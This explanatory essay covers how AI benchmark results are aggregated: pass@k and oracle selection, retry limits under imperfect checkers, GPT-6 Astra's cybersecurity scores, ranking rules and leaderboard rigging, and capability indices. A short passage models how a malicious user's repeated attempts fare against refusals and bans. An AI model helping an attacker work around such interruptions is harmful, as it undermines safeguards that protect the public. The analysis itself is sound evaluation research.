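Pass@k assumes that someone can pick out a successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of the best of $k$ attempts, chosen by an oracle that already knows the tests. One version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% with 100 attempts and the tests to choose among them. It solved 44.5% when the researchers chose without the tests, taking the program to which the model gave the highest average probability, so most of the gain depended on using the tests to choose.

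Newer work finds the same gap outside programming. *ScaleDiag* (2026) tested whether models can find the right place to click on a screen. When a perfect judge chose among eight attempts, accuracy rose by 5.1 to 11.0 points across four models. Choosing the most central of the eight points instead changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 points, because the correct point was often rare. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), a small model solved 51.8% of the easier problems when it always took its most probable next word, while 16 varied attempts included a right answer for 89.9%. On two harder sets, the paper's method for choosing an answer closed only 29% and 13% of the gap between a majority vote and perfect selection.

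*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting stops improving with more attempts because it can only return the model's most common answer. A checker that can confirm a rare correct answer avoids this limit, but the paper notes that few fields have a reliable one.

An imperfect checker also limits how much retrying can help. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied incorrect programs that pass their tests. Let $p$ be the probability that an attempt is correct, and $f$ the probability that it is wrong but passes the check. Retrying until an attempt passes gives a correct answer with probability $p/(p+f)$, and allowing more attempts can't raise that probability. They report that when a wrong answer does harm, the best number of attempts is often below ten.

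Getting caught or banned has a similar effect. If this happens with probability $d$ after each failed attempt, the person's chance of ever succeeding is $p/(p+(1-p)d)$. The table applies both formulas, with a limit of ten attempts, to Model 2, which succeeds on 40% of attempts.

| Conditions for Model 2 | Chance of a correct result |
|---|---|
| Perfect checker, failures cost nothing | 99.4% |
| 10% of attempts are wrong but pass the check | 80% |
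| Half of all failures end in a ban | 57% |
| Every failure ends in a ban | 40% |

Model 1's success rate stays at 50% when failures lead to bans, because retries never helped it. Model 2 is therefore the more capable tool for an attacker only if fewer than about two thirds of failures lead to a ban. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also relies on refusals, blocks and bans to interrupt malicious users in biology and chemistry, where it expects them to need repeated help over many steps.

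Repeated attempts also cost money and take time. With a perfect checker, the expected number of attempts per success is $1/p$, which is 2.5 for Model 2 but 100 for a task with a success rate of 1%. Some tasks remain unsolved however many attempts are made. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) found that doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of tasks solved at least once from 79.0% to only 79.2%.

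### GPT-6 Astra's scores by attempt

Based on automated tests and expert assessments, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Three of the tests combine the results of repeated attempts in different ways.

CyScenarioBench contains ten long, multi-stage attack scenarios. Astra solved nine of them at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. Irregular, the security company that ran the test, reports the same figures in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved six scenarios at least once and averaged 27%. Astra's score is 1.5 times Sol's by scenarios solved and 2.2 times by average success. If the nine scenarios were equally hard for Astra, it succeeded on about two thirds of its attempts at each, so an attacker would rarely need more than a few tries. But neither company states the number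 of attempts per scenario, so "nine of ten" is a pass@k score with an unknown $k$.

SRE-Bench tests whether models can work out what a program does without its source code. It has 262 challenges with six objectives each, and an attempt counts only if it meets all six. Meeting three objectives in one attempt and the other three in the next does not count.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Failures recovered by three more attempts |
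|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% | 29% |

The pass rates come from OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*. If all the challenges had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% of them within four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, so most of its failures were on challenges it never solved in four attempts. Astra's failures were mostly due to chance, and it failed all four attempts on only two challenges.

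Astra's four attempts used about a quarter as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) as Sol's four. Comparing Astra's four attempts with one of Sol's is fairer than comparing four with four, because the two models then use roughly equal numbers of tokens. On that comparison, Astra scores 99.2% and Sol scores 55.9%.

ExploitBench covers 41 known vulnerabilities in a browser component and marks 16 milestones on the way to a complete exploit. For each vulnerability, it counts the distinct milestones the model reached across five attempts, and gives full credit if any attempt reached the final one. It then averages over the 41 vulnerabilities. If one attempt reached milestones 1 to 6 and another reached 4 to 10, the pooled score would be 10 out of 16, although neither attempt reached more than seven. Astra scored 100%, but its score would be the same whether it produced a complete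 exploit in all five attempts at each vulnerability or in only one.

OpenAI warns that the 100% may be too high, because Astra's training data may have included these older vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability but succeeded by using another that it recalled. On an internal version of the test with vulnerabilities disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

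Each score in the announcement is also the highest the model achieved at any reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long it thinks. Using the highest score makes sense for a dangerous capability, since an attacker would also choose the best setting. But a customer who uses the default setting may get worse results.

### How many attempts a ranking needs

In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) ran 20 models 80 times on each of 120 problems from four mathematics contests. They compared 72 ranking methods using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. With all 80 attempts, the methods agreed closely with a ranking by mean accuracy, with an average tau of 0.93 to 0.95 depending on the contest. Between 19 and 34 methods gave exactly the same order.

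Pass@2 differed more on the hardest contest, where the models averaged 33%. Its tau there was 0.937, so about six of the 190 pairs of models changed places. With only one attempt per problem, even the best methods reached a tau of just 0.79 on that contest, or about 20 pairs in the wrong order. For ordinary accuracy on problems like these, more attempts improve a ranking more than a more sophisticated formula does.

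Hariri and colleagues also tried to make the one-attempt rankings more stable by adding a run in which the model always picks its most probable next word. This moved the ranking closer to the 80-attempt order on three contests but further from it on the hardest contest, where the two ways of running the models gave the least similar results.

Their finding does not hold for every suite or for large values of $k$, as Kimi-K3's scores show. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that training that rewards answers a program can check may raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. The paper therefore reports pass@k at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 attempts. A developer who compared two versions of a model only at pass@1 could miss that the newer one solves fewer problems when given many attempts.

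### What a report has to disclose

Readers need to know both $k$, the number of attempts in the measure, and $n$, the number run for each task. A pass@8 of 60% is much less certain when it comes from 8 attempts per task than from 200. Readers also need to know whether the evaluator used the counting estimator or the shortcut, and whether crashes and refusals counted as failures.

The amount of computation allowed for each attempt matters as much as the number of attempts. Li and colleagues ran most models at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, and the results might differ with more effort or a higher limit. The best settings may also depend on $k$. For one model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature (the setting for randomness) was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because variety helps when only one attempt has to succeed. *Dependable Long-Horizon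 LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the cost per success must include failed attempts and the work of reviewing them, and that both estimators assume independent attempts. That assumption fails if an agent can find files from its previous attempt.

Evaluators also have to state whether the final answer was selected by a perfect checker, by a vote, by the model itself or by nobody. Even then, the wording can be unclear. OpenAI defines pass@4 on SRE-Bench as "the maximum accuracy achieved by any of the trials", which could mean the best of four complete runs through the suite. According to the announcement, however, Astra solved 99.2% of tasks "within four attempts", so the best attempt was chosen separately for each task.

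Publishing the number of successes on each task would let readers calculate any of these measures, up to $k=n$. For a suite with 16 attempts per task, a summary needs only 17 numbers: how many tasks the model solved zero times, once, twice and so on up to 16.

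## Ranking models by mean, median or tasks won

The mean, median and interquartile mean rank models by the size of their scores. Mean win rate, Borda count and Kemeny consensus use only the order of the models on each task, so the tasks don't need a common scale. The table applies all six rules to models A, B and C from the opening example. From best to worst, the models ranked C, A, B on tasks 1 and 2; A, B, C on tasks 3 and 4; and B, C, A on task 5.

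| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 77 | 75 | 72.4 | A, B, C |
| Median | 90 | 75 | 60 | A, B, C |
| Interquartile mean | 90 | 75 | 71 | A, B, C |
| Mean win rate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | A, C, B |
| Borda count | 6 | 4 | 5 | A, C, B |
| Kemeny consensus | | | | A, B, C or C, A, B (tied) |

Five of the rules put A first, but they disagree about B and C. That matters to a buyer who cannot afford A.

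### Rules that use the scores

One extreme score can move the mean a long way but barely affects the median, so in the opening example A leads B by 15 points on the median but only 2 on the mean. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* mentions a drawback of the median, that many models can tie on it.

The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With five tasks, a quarter is 1.25 scores, so the table drops one from each end. C's remaining scores of 98, 60 and 55 average 71. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommended this rule for comparing systems that learn by trial and error. The interquartile mean is less affected by outliers than the mean, and it uses the values of half the scores, while the median uses only one or two.

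That paper pools all runs on all tasks before trimming, so the rule can drop a system's worst runs. *SUN* (2026) tests ways for a learning system to explore its surroundings. One version of its method, for example, collapsed in some runs of the two hardest mazes. That version ranks fifth by median but second by interquartile mean, because the interquartile mean trimmed those runs. *SUN* counts this in favour of the interquartile mean because it reports typical performance. Someone who needs the system to work every time would want the collapses to count.

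*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that the interquartile mean encourages developers to neglect the tasks in the top and bottom quarters, especially the bottom. In the table, A's interquartile mean would still be 90 if its score on task 5 were 0 or 85 instead of 20.

### Rules that use only the order

A model's mean win rate is the share of its rivals that it beats on each task, averaged over all tasks. A beats one of its two rivals on tasks 1 and 2, both on tasks 3 and 4, and neither on task 5, so its mean win rate is 0.6. The Borda count gives a model one point for each rival it beats on each task, so A gets 6. When no scores tie, the two rules produce the same order.

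Changing the scale of the scores doesn't affect either rule. Neither depends on the margin of a win, so C's 4-point win over A on task 1 counts as much as B's 52-point win over A on task 5.

Under Kemeny consensus, the evaluator looks for the order of models that conflicts least with the tasks' own rankings. An order's conflicts are counted by taking each pair of models and counting the tasks that rank the pair the other way round. The order A, B, C conflicts with one task over A and B, three over A and C, and two over B and C, for a total of six. The order C, A, B also has six conflicts, and the Borda order, A, C, B, has seven.

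Three models can be ordered in six ways, but 30 models can be ordered in about $2.7 \times 10^{32}$, and finding the best order is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every large case. Colombo and colleagues therefore approximate it with the Borda count, which never produces more than five times the minimum number of conflicts. If one model beats each rival on most tasks, Kemeny consensus always ranks it first, but the Borda count may not.

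In the three-model example, no model beats both of the others. A beats B on four tasks, B beats C on three, and C beats A on three. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in elections. Kemeny consensus breaks a three-way cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, but two majorities here are equally narrow, so the result is a tie.

### How one model can reverse the order of two others

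C has a higher mean win rate than B, 0.5 to 0.4. If A's developer withdraws A, the win rates depend only on how B and C compare with each other. B beats C on three of the five tasks, so B now leads by 0.6 to 0.4, although neither model has changed. C had led because it beat A on three tasks, while B beat A on only one.

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* is the principle that adding or removing a third model should not change the order of two others. Developers can exploit rules that break it, such as mean win rate. Suppose B's developer submits three copies of B that score one, two and three points less than B on every task. B beats all three copies on every task, so its mean win rate rises from 0.4 to 0.76. A's rises only to 0.72 and C's falls to 0.44, so B moves from last place to first without improving.

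The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that this weakness is hard to avoid. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate Arrow's theorem with tasks as voters and models as candidates. In plain terms, it concerns four conditions:

- The rule gives a consistent overall order for every possible combination of task rankings.
- If every task puts model X above model Y, the overall ranking does too.
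- No single task always decides the overall ranking.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how each task orders X and Y.

With three or more models, no rule that uses only the task rankings can meet all four conditions. The last condition requires the rule to rank each pair of models separately. If all tasks count equally, the natural way to do this is by majority of tasks, but in the example that puts A above B, B above C and C above A, a cycle that gives no overall ranking. Mean win rate avoids the cycle by also counting results against third models, which breaks the last condition.

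The theorem does not cover the mean, because the mean uses the scores themselves and not only the rankings. A's mean is 77 and B's is 75 whether or not C takes part. The order of the means can also change when no task ranking does. If A's score on task 5 fell from 20 to 5, A would still come last on that task, but its mean would drop to 74, below B's.

However, the mean assumes that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on any other. Zhang and Hardt warn that this can be false even when the scales look alike, because points are easier to gain on some tasks, and the mean then favors progress on those tasks. If scores are min-max scaled before averaging, adding another model can also change the order of two models already ranked, as the earlier example with a weak fourth model showed.

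### Re-ranking published leaderboards

Colombo and colleagues compared the mean with the Borda count on three language leaderboards: GLUE (105 systems), SuperGLUE (24) and XTREME (15). Each leaderboard had the same winner under both methods, and the full rankings were similar, with Kendall's tau between 0.82 and 0.92. Some lower places changed. For example, one system on XTREME ranked third by mean but sixth by Borda count.

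The results differed far more when they ranked systems on each individual text, using nine text-generation datasets in which several automatic metrics score every output. They compared the mean with two versions of the Borda count. One version pooled all texts and metrics, while the other ranked the systems on each metric first and then combined those rankings. The three rules produced three different winners on eight of the nine datasets.

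They also simulated 20 systems with a known true order and reversed that order on some of 20 tasks. The mean put more than three quarters of all pairs in the wrong order once two to five tasks were reversed, depending on how far apart the systems were. The two-stage Borda count did so only after ten or eleven. The simulation somewhat favours ranks, because scores were spread at least as widely on the reversed tasks as on the others, and this spread affects only the mean.

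Rofin and colleagues found more changes in first place. They applied eight voting rules to GLUE, SuperGLUE and VALUE, a suite of video tasks. The number of rules that did not choose the same winner as the mean was two on GLUE, three on VALUE and seven on SuperGLUE. On SuperGLUE, three rules put the human baseline first and another tied it with the leading system. On GLUE, ranking by tasks won moved the human baseline up 13 places to second, because humans were best on several tasks despite a lower average.

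One experiment measured how often adding a system changes the order of two others. It started with two random systems and added the rest one by one. On GLUE, the original two changed order about eight times per trial under the Borda count and about three times under the Copeland rule, which scores a system by the number of rivals it beats on most tasks minus the number it loses to. Their order never changed under the mean.

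Zhang and Hardt asked whether suites with more varied tasks have less stable rankings. They measured *diversity* by how much the ranking of models differs from task to task, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for random ones. To measure *sensitivity*, they searched for the irrelevant changes that would alter the overall ranking most. For seven suites that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random labels. For eleven that use win rates, they started with the top fifth of the models and added weaker ones.

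Suites with more diverse tasks were also more sensitive. Measured as the share of model pairs that changed order, sensitivity had a correlation with diversity of 0.96 for suites that average scores and 0.61 for suites that use win rates. The first Open LLM Leaderboard, with six very different tasks, had a diversity of 0.82, and label changes could reverse the order of 54% of its model pairs. SuperGLUE had a diversity of 0.13, and label changes could reverse 12% of its pairs.

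Some of this follows from the definitions. If every task ranks X above Y, neither relabelling nor adding a model can reverse them, so a suite with no diversity has no sensitivity. The label changes are also less irrelevant than they sound, because random labels shrink the gaps between models on a task, which in effect lowers its weight, and the search could replace about 99% of a task's labels. A milder version, which left at least half the labels intact so that no task had more than twice the weight of another, is more worrying because one of the 100 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could still move about 45 places.

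The win-rate results need a similar adjustment. On more than half of the eleven suites, adding models could shift a leading model's rank by at least half the length of the top group. But seven of those suites had only 26 models each, so the top group had about five models, and a shift of two places counted as half its length.

### When a consistent ranking is possible

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must handle every possible combination of rankings, but real tests may produce only some of them. Gordienko and colleagues looked for combinations in which majority voting works, using HELM's results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In their main analysis, the voters are metrics, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and each subject gets its own ranking.

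Ranking one model above another when it wins on more metrics can produce cycles. In formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on speed and length. A search through the available metrics and models found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging the metrics' rankings avoids cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. In 44 subjects, adding one model to the 15 most accurate changed the order of some of those 15.

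Any one of three conditions guarantees that ranking models by the majority of metrics gives a consistent order, and that other models don't affect how any two are ranked against each other. The first two conditions guarantee this only when the number of metrics is odd.

- *Single-peaked* rankings: the models can stand in one line, such as from small to large, so that each metric has a favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side.
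- *Group-separable* rankings: any selection of the models splits into two groups, and each metric puts one whole group above the other.
- *Distance-restricted* rankings: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

With three models, rankings are single-peaked if at least one model never comes last. On questions about human ageing, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older version of GPT-4 had the shortest output. The older GPT-4 never came last, and it beat each of the other two models on two of the three metrics. In the example with A, B and C, every model comes last on some task, so the rankings aren't single-peaked and a cycle can occur.

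The paper tested 83 sets of three to nine models with 42 sets of metrics, for 3,486 combinations. Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 41% of the combinations, group separability for 35%, and the distance restriction for 13%. At least one of these conditions held in all subjects for 46.5%. The kind of metric made a large difference, as these shares of individual subject rankings show for sets of three metrics.

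| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Consistent majority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three for accuracy | 99.98% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Two for accuracy, one for efficiency | 82.4% | 88.3% | 99.9% |
| One for accuracy, two for efficiency | 39.8% | 53.6% | 80.8% |

The conditions hold most often when the metrics already agree, which is when they are least useful. The accuracy metrics nearly always agree because they differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow around an answer. When speed and length are considered alongside accuracy, about one in five subject rankings is inconsistent.

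Most of the comparisons also involved few models. With three metrics, majorities gave a consistent order 98% of the time for three models and 80% for nine. Random rankings would give 94% and 14%, so real results are more orderly than chance, but a leaderboard with dozens of models probably contains a cycle. The small size of most comparisons also explains how the paper could find cycles in 51 subjects and still report consistent majorities in 94% of its comparisons.

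### How many datasets a developer has to train for

A developer can raise a model's score on a test by training it on the test's data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* measures a ranking's robustness by the smallest number of datasets a developer would have to train on to put its model in first place. It assumes that training gives the model a perfect score on the chosen datasets and leaves its other scores unchanged.

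In the three-model example, B's developer could win under the mean by training on any one task. B trails A by 2 points on average, or 10 in total, and a perfect score on one task adds at least 22. One task is also enough under mean win rate, but the developer needs two to beat A and C on a majority of tasks, and three to win under the median. The median requires three because A's median is 90 and B has no score that high.

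On real leaderboards the order was different. The table gives the number of datasets that the median model would need.

| Rule | MMLU, 57 subjects | BIG-Bench Hard, 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority against every rival | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The MMLU results cover 22 models, and those for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, cover 4,507. A constructed example shows why a developer must train on more of the tasks to match the leader by mean win rate than by mean score. Suppose the leader scores 80% on every task and beats 90% of its rivals, while a model in the middle scores 70% and beats half. If the middle model's developer trains it on a share $x$ of the tasks and it then scores 100% on them, its mean score becomes $70 + 30x$, which reaches 80 when $x$ is one third. Its win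 rate becomes about $0.5 + 0.5x$, which reaches 0.9 only when $x$ is four fifths. The gap in win rate closes more slowly because a model can at most beat all its rivals on a task, however high it scores.

The gap is smaller for models that are already near the top, which have the most to gain from cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, training on at most five tasks would put 0.98% of the models (about 44) in first place under the mean, 0.49% (about 22) under mean win rate and 0.33% (about 15) under majority voting.

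The paper also proves that finding the cheapest set of datasets is NP-hard under mean win rate. That difficulty offers little protection in practice, since standard software was enough to compute exact answers for both suites.

The measure counts only training, but a developer can also exploit mean win rate by submitting weaker copies of a model, as described above. The 4,507 entries for BIG-Bench Hard came from only 718 accounts, so leaderboards already contain many related models. A leaderboard that uses win rates should at least limit each developer to one entry per comparison. Keeping one model per account barely changed the paper's result, as the median model needed 21 tasks instead of 22.

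### Ranks or score differences

The case for ranks is strongest when the tasks have no common unit. According to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, HELM adopted mean win rate because its tests used different metrics. In 2025 its successor, HELM Capabilities, switched to the mean score, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared and partly because small differences in score can change them.

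When models are compared by rank, a small gain counts most on tasks where many of them have similar scores. If 20 models score between 90 and 91 on a task, a one-point gain can take a model from last place to first and raise its win rate there from 0 to 1. On a task where the models are ten points apart, a nine-point gain may change nothing.

Ranks also discard large differences that a user would notice. Suppose X beats Y by one point on each of four tasks and loses by 40 on the fifth. X has a mean win rate of 0.8, but Y's mean score is 7.2 points higher. If all five scores are percentages of customers' requests handled correctly, and the requests are equally common, a company that chose X would mishandle many more requests than one that chose Y. If the fifth score is a running time or a rubric grade on an arbitrary scale, the 40 points may mean very little, and the four wins are better evidence.

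The mean is therefore the better rule when equal differences in score, rescaled if necessary, have roughly equal value to the user. When nobody can defend that assumption, majority comparisons are better than win rates for choosing between two models, because other models can't affect the result. For ranking more than two models, Rofin and colleagues recommend the Borda count if every position matters, a rule that counts first places if the user wants specialists, and one that counts last places if the user wants to avoid weak spots.

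### When to withhold a single ranking

Gordienko and colleagues propose a procedure for cases in which none of their conditions holds. The evaluator first checks whether the majorities still form a consistent order. If they don't, the evaluator looks for one model that beats every other and reports only that winner. If there is none, the evaluator reports a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, along with the conflicting results within the group.

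They tested this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a public collection, with seven classification methods judged by accuracy and two measures of speed. Only four datasets met one of the conditions, but 40 had a consistent order. Another 21 had a clear winner without a full ranking, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist of fewer than seven methods. Small changes in the measurements are also less likely to change the winner than the full ranking. On MMLU, where the majorities had given a consistent order, changes of up to 10% in running times could not change the winner in 86% of cases, and could not change the full ranking in 67%.

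The shortlist includes all three models, A, B and C, so the procedure does not narrow the choice. An evaluator who knows that the five scores are comparable can still rank the models by mean. Otherwise, a table of the separate scores is less misleading than any of the six rankings.

A single ranking can also mislead when users want different things. Public leaderboards such as LMArena ask people which of two answers they prefer and fit one strength score per model to the votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) shows that two different populations can produce identical votes and so the same ranking. In a constructed example, half the users of one site rank three models X, Y, Z and the other half Z, Y, X. On another site, half rank them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y. Every pair of models ties on both sites, even though Y is everyone's second choice on the first site and, on the second,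 the favourite of half the users and the last choice of the rest.

One remedy is to publish several rankings. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) computes 389 of them and estimates how well each one predicts a given user's vote. Another is to replace the ranking with a *maximal lottery*, a set of probabilities for choosing each model such that no single model would beat the random choice on average. For A, B and C those probabilities are 20%, 20% and 60%. C gets the highest probability because it beats A, and A beats B by a wide margin, even though C has the lowest mean of the three and scores only 50 on task 5.

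Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, found more generally that these lotteries can favour models that do very badly on particular tasks or for particular groups of users. They instead choose the probabilities that give the best worst-case result when the mix of preferences shifts within plausible limits. On large sets of human votes, this method identified a stable group of top models, which a leaderboard could publish without ranking the models within it.

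## Weighted indices and latent scores for tracking and forecasting

Forecasting when models will reach some level of ability requires a score that means the same thing from year to year, which a ranking cannot provide. Forecasters mostly use a weighted mean of test scores or a *latent score*, an ability estimate fitted to results on many tests of differing difficulty. Either way, the result depends on how much each test counts.

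### Where weights come from

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that combines nine tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, in which four categories count for 25% each. The last column of this table shows how much each test would count if the company pooled all the tasks and questions.

| Test | Category | Items | Weight in the index | Weight by number of items |
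|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Knowledge work | 91 | 15% | 1.8% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Knowledge work | 657 | 5% | 12.7% |
| GDP.pdf | Knowledge work | 100 | 5% | 1.9% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Coding | 132 | 15% | 2.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 66 | 10% | 1.3% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Science | 70 | 15% | 1.4% |
| CritPt, hard subset | Science | 40 | 10% | 0.8% |
| AA-Omniscience | General | 3,000 | 15% | 58.2% |
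| HLE-Diamond | General | 1,000 | 10% | 19.4% |

Pooling the items would make the index mostly a measure of short question answering, because AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond supply 78% of them. Weighting the nine tests equally would be less lopsided, but knowledge work would count for a third of the index and each other category for 22%, only because knowledge work has three tests and the others have two.

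The weights are a matter of judgement, and they are easier to judge as trade-offs. AA-Omniscience's 15% consists of 10% for accuracy and 5% for not guessing when the model doesn't know. If a model's rate of such guesses rose from 10% to 60%, its index score would fall by 2.5 points, and a gain of 17 points on FrontierCode would make up for that. A software company might accept that exchange, but a law firm probably wouldn't. Some of the tests have strict conditions of their own. AutomationBench-AA, for example, gives zero for any task in which the model breaks a guardrail, though good results elsewhere can still offset those zeros.

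Weights can also reflect economic value, such as each category's share of a company's work. Raschka (2026) calculated category scores for Mistral Large 4 of 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general knowledge. Weighting the four categories equally gives about 26, in line with the official total. A consultancy that put 70% on knowledge work and 10% on each other category would get 34.8, while a software company that put 70% on coding and 10% on each other category would get 21.8. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance.

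### Near-duplicate tasks

A designer can change the weights unintentionally by adding a task. Suppose the five-task suite from the opening example gains a sixth task that is nearly a copy of task 5, and every model gets the same score on both. Under equal weights, A's mean falls from 77 to 67.5, B's from 75 to 74.5 and C's from 72.4 to 68.7. The suite measures nothing new, but A drops from first place to last because the skill behind task 5 now has a third of the weight instead of a fifth. If the two tasks split the original fifth, at 10% each, all three means would stay the same.

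Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, extend this remedy to tasks that are similar but not identical. The designer first chooses a measure of distance, so that similar tasks lie close together, and then applies a formula that turns the tasks' positions into weights. Berriaud and Wattenhofer want the formula to meet five conditions:

- Every task has some weight.
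- Tasks in symmetrical positions have equal weights.
- Tasks that are very close together have nearly equal weights.
- A small change in the tasks changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of a task has almost no effect on the weights of tasks far from it.

If a group of near-copies must always keep the weight of the original task, nearly identical tasks can get very different weights. Suppose one task lies far from three others that are close together, so the cluster gets half the total weight. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, they get an eighth each and the third gets a quarter. If all three are equally far apart, each gets a sixth. As the cluster shrinks, the two arrangements become almost identical, but in the first one the third task still has twice the weight of each of its neighbours. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore let weight shift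 among tasks within a set distance of a new copy. They show how to construct suitable formulas when tasks are points in ordinary Euclidean space.

The designer still has to choose how to measure the distance between tests. Correlation between models' scores is one option, though it can be high even for tests of different skills, because strong models do well on most tests. Similar formats may be a better sign that two tests measure the same skill. In the Artificial Analysis index, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science belong to different categories, but both require a model to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, and together they make up 25% of the index. If skill with a terminal largely decides both results, that skill has as much weight as a whole category.

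### Re-weighting a published table

Results from five tasks that Anthropic used to test its models' ability to do AI research show what re-weighting can change. They appear in *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel, best result | **399×** | 190× | 252× |
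| Forecasting a time series, error (lower is better) | **4.55** | 5.8 | 5.71 |
| Speeding up language-model training, average | **52×** | 34× | 17× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, highest score | **30.87** | 20.96 | 19.48 |
| Writing a compiler, tests passed | **77.2%** | 65.8% | 69.4% |

Mythos Preview leads every row, so it stays first under any positive weights, but second place depends on the weights. If Mythos Preview's result on each task counts as 100, equal weights give Opus 4.6 a mean of 68.9 and Opus 4.5 a mean of 65.7. If the kernel task counts for 40% and the others for 15% each, Opus 4.5 passes Opus 4.6, 65.1 to 63.6. Before Mythos Preview existed, a change in weights like this would have changed which model came first.

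The two older models swap ranks when the kernel task's weight exceeds about a third. If Opus 4.5's results are set to 100 instead, the weight must exceed a half, because rescaling the scores changes how much each task contributes at a given weight.

### One ability score from many tests

A weighted mean is hard to use for tracking progress over more than a few years. According to Epoch AI, a research group, tests tend to saturate within one to three years, with leading models scoring close to the maximum. Index designers then replace them. Version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, for example, dropped three tests that leading models had largely mastered, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. GPT-5.2 led that version with 51. Comparing that 51 with a score under version 5 can't show how much models have improved,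 because the tests changed as well as the models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this break by estimating the difficulty of each test along with the ability of each model. It draws on 41 tests, according to Epoch AI's overview. Each test has a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the expected score of a model with a given ability:

$$s_b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C-D_b)}}.$$

Here $C$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the test's difficulty (the ability at which a model is expected to score half) and $a_b$ is the steepness of the curve. These values are fitted together for all models and tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. GPT-5 mini, at medium reasoning effort, has an index value of 142. It scored 78% on a set of practice problems for a school mathematics contest but only 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder test.

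A hypothetical example shows how a mean score levels off while ability keeps rising. Three tests have difficulties of 120, 130 and 140, with a slope of 0.2, and each new model's ability is 10 points higher than the last one's.

| Ability | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 88% | 50% | 12% | 50% |
| 140 | 98% | 88% | 50% | 79% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| 160 | 99.97% | 99.8% | 98% | 99% |

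Equal gains in ability raise the mean by 29 points, then 17, then 4. Someone who looked only at the mean might conclude that progress had almost stopped. Adding a fourth test with a difficulty of 160 makes the gap between the last two models obvious again, because they score 12% and 50% on it.

The same calculation handles missing results. Suppose the model with an ability of 130 takes only tests 1 and 2, and the model with an ability of 140 takes only tests 2 and 3. Both average 69%, but the fitted scores differ by 10 points because the second model took harder tests. In general, according to the manual for the statistics program Stata, if a statistical model of this kind fits exactly, a person's estimated ability should be the same whichever questions the estimate uses. Real tests never fit exactly, and Epoch AI requires at least four results before it publishes a model's score.

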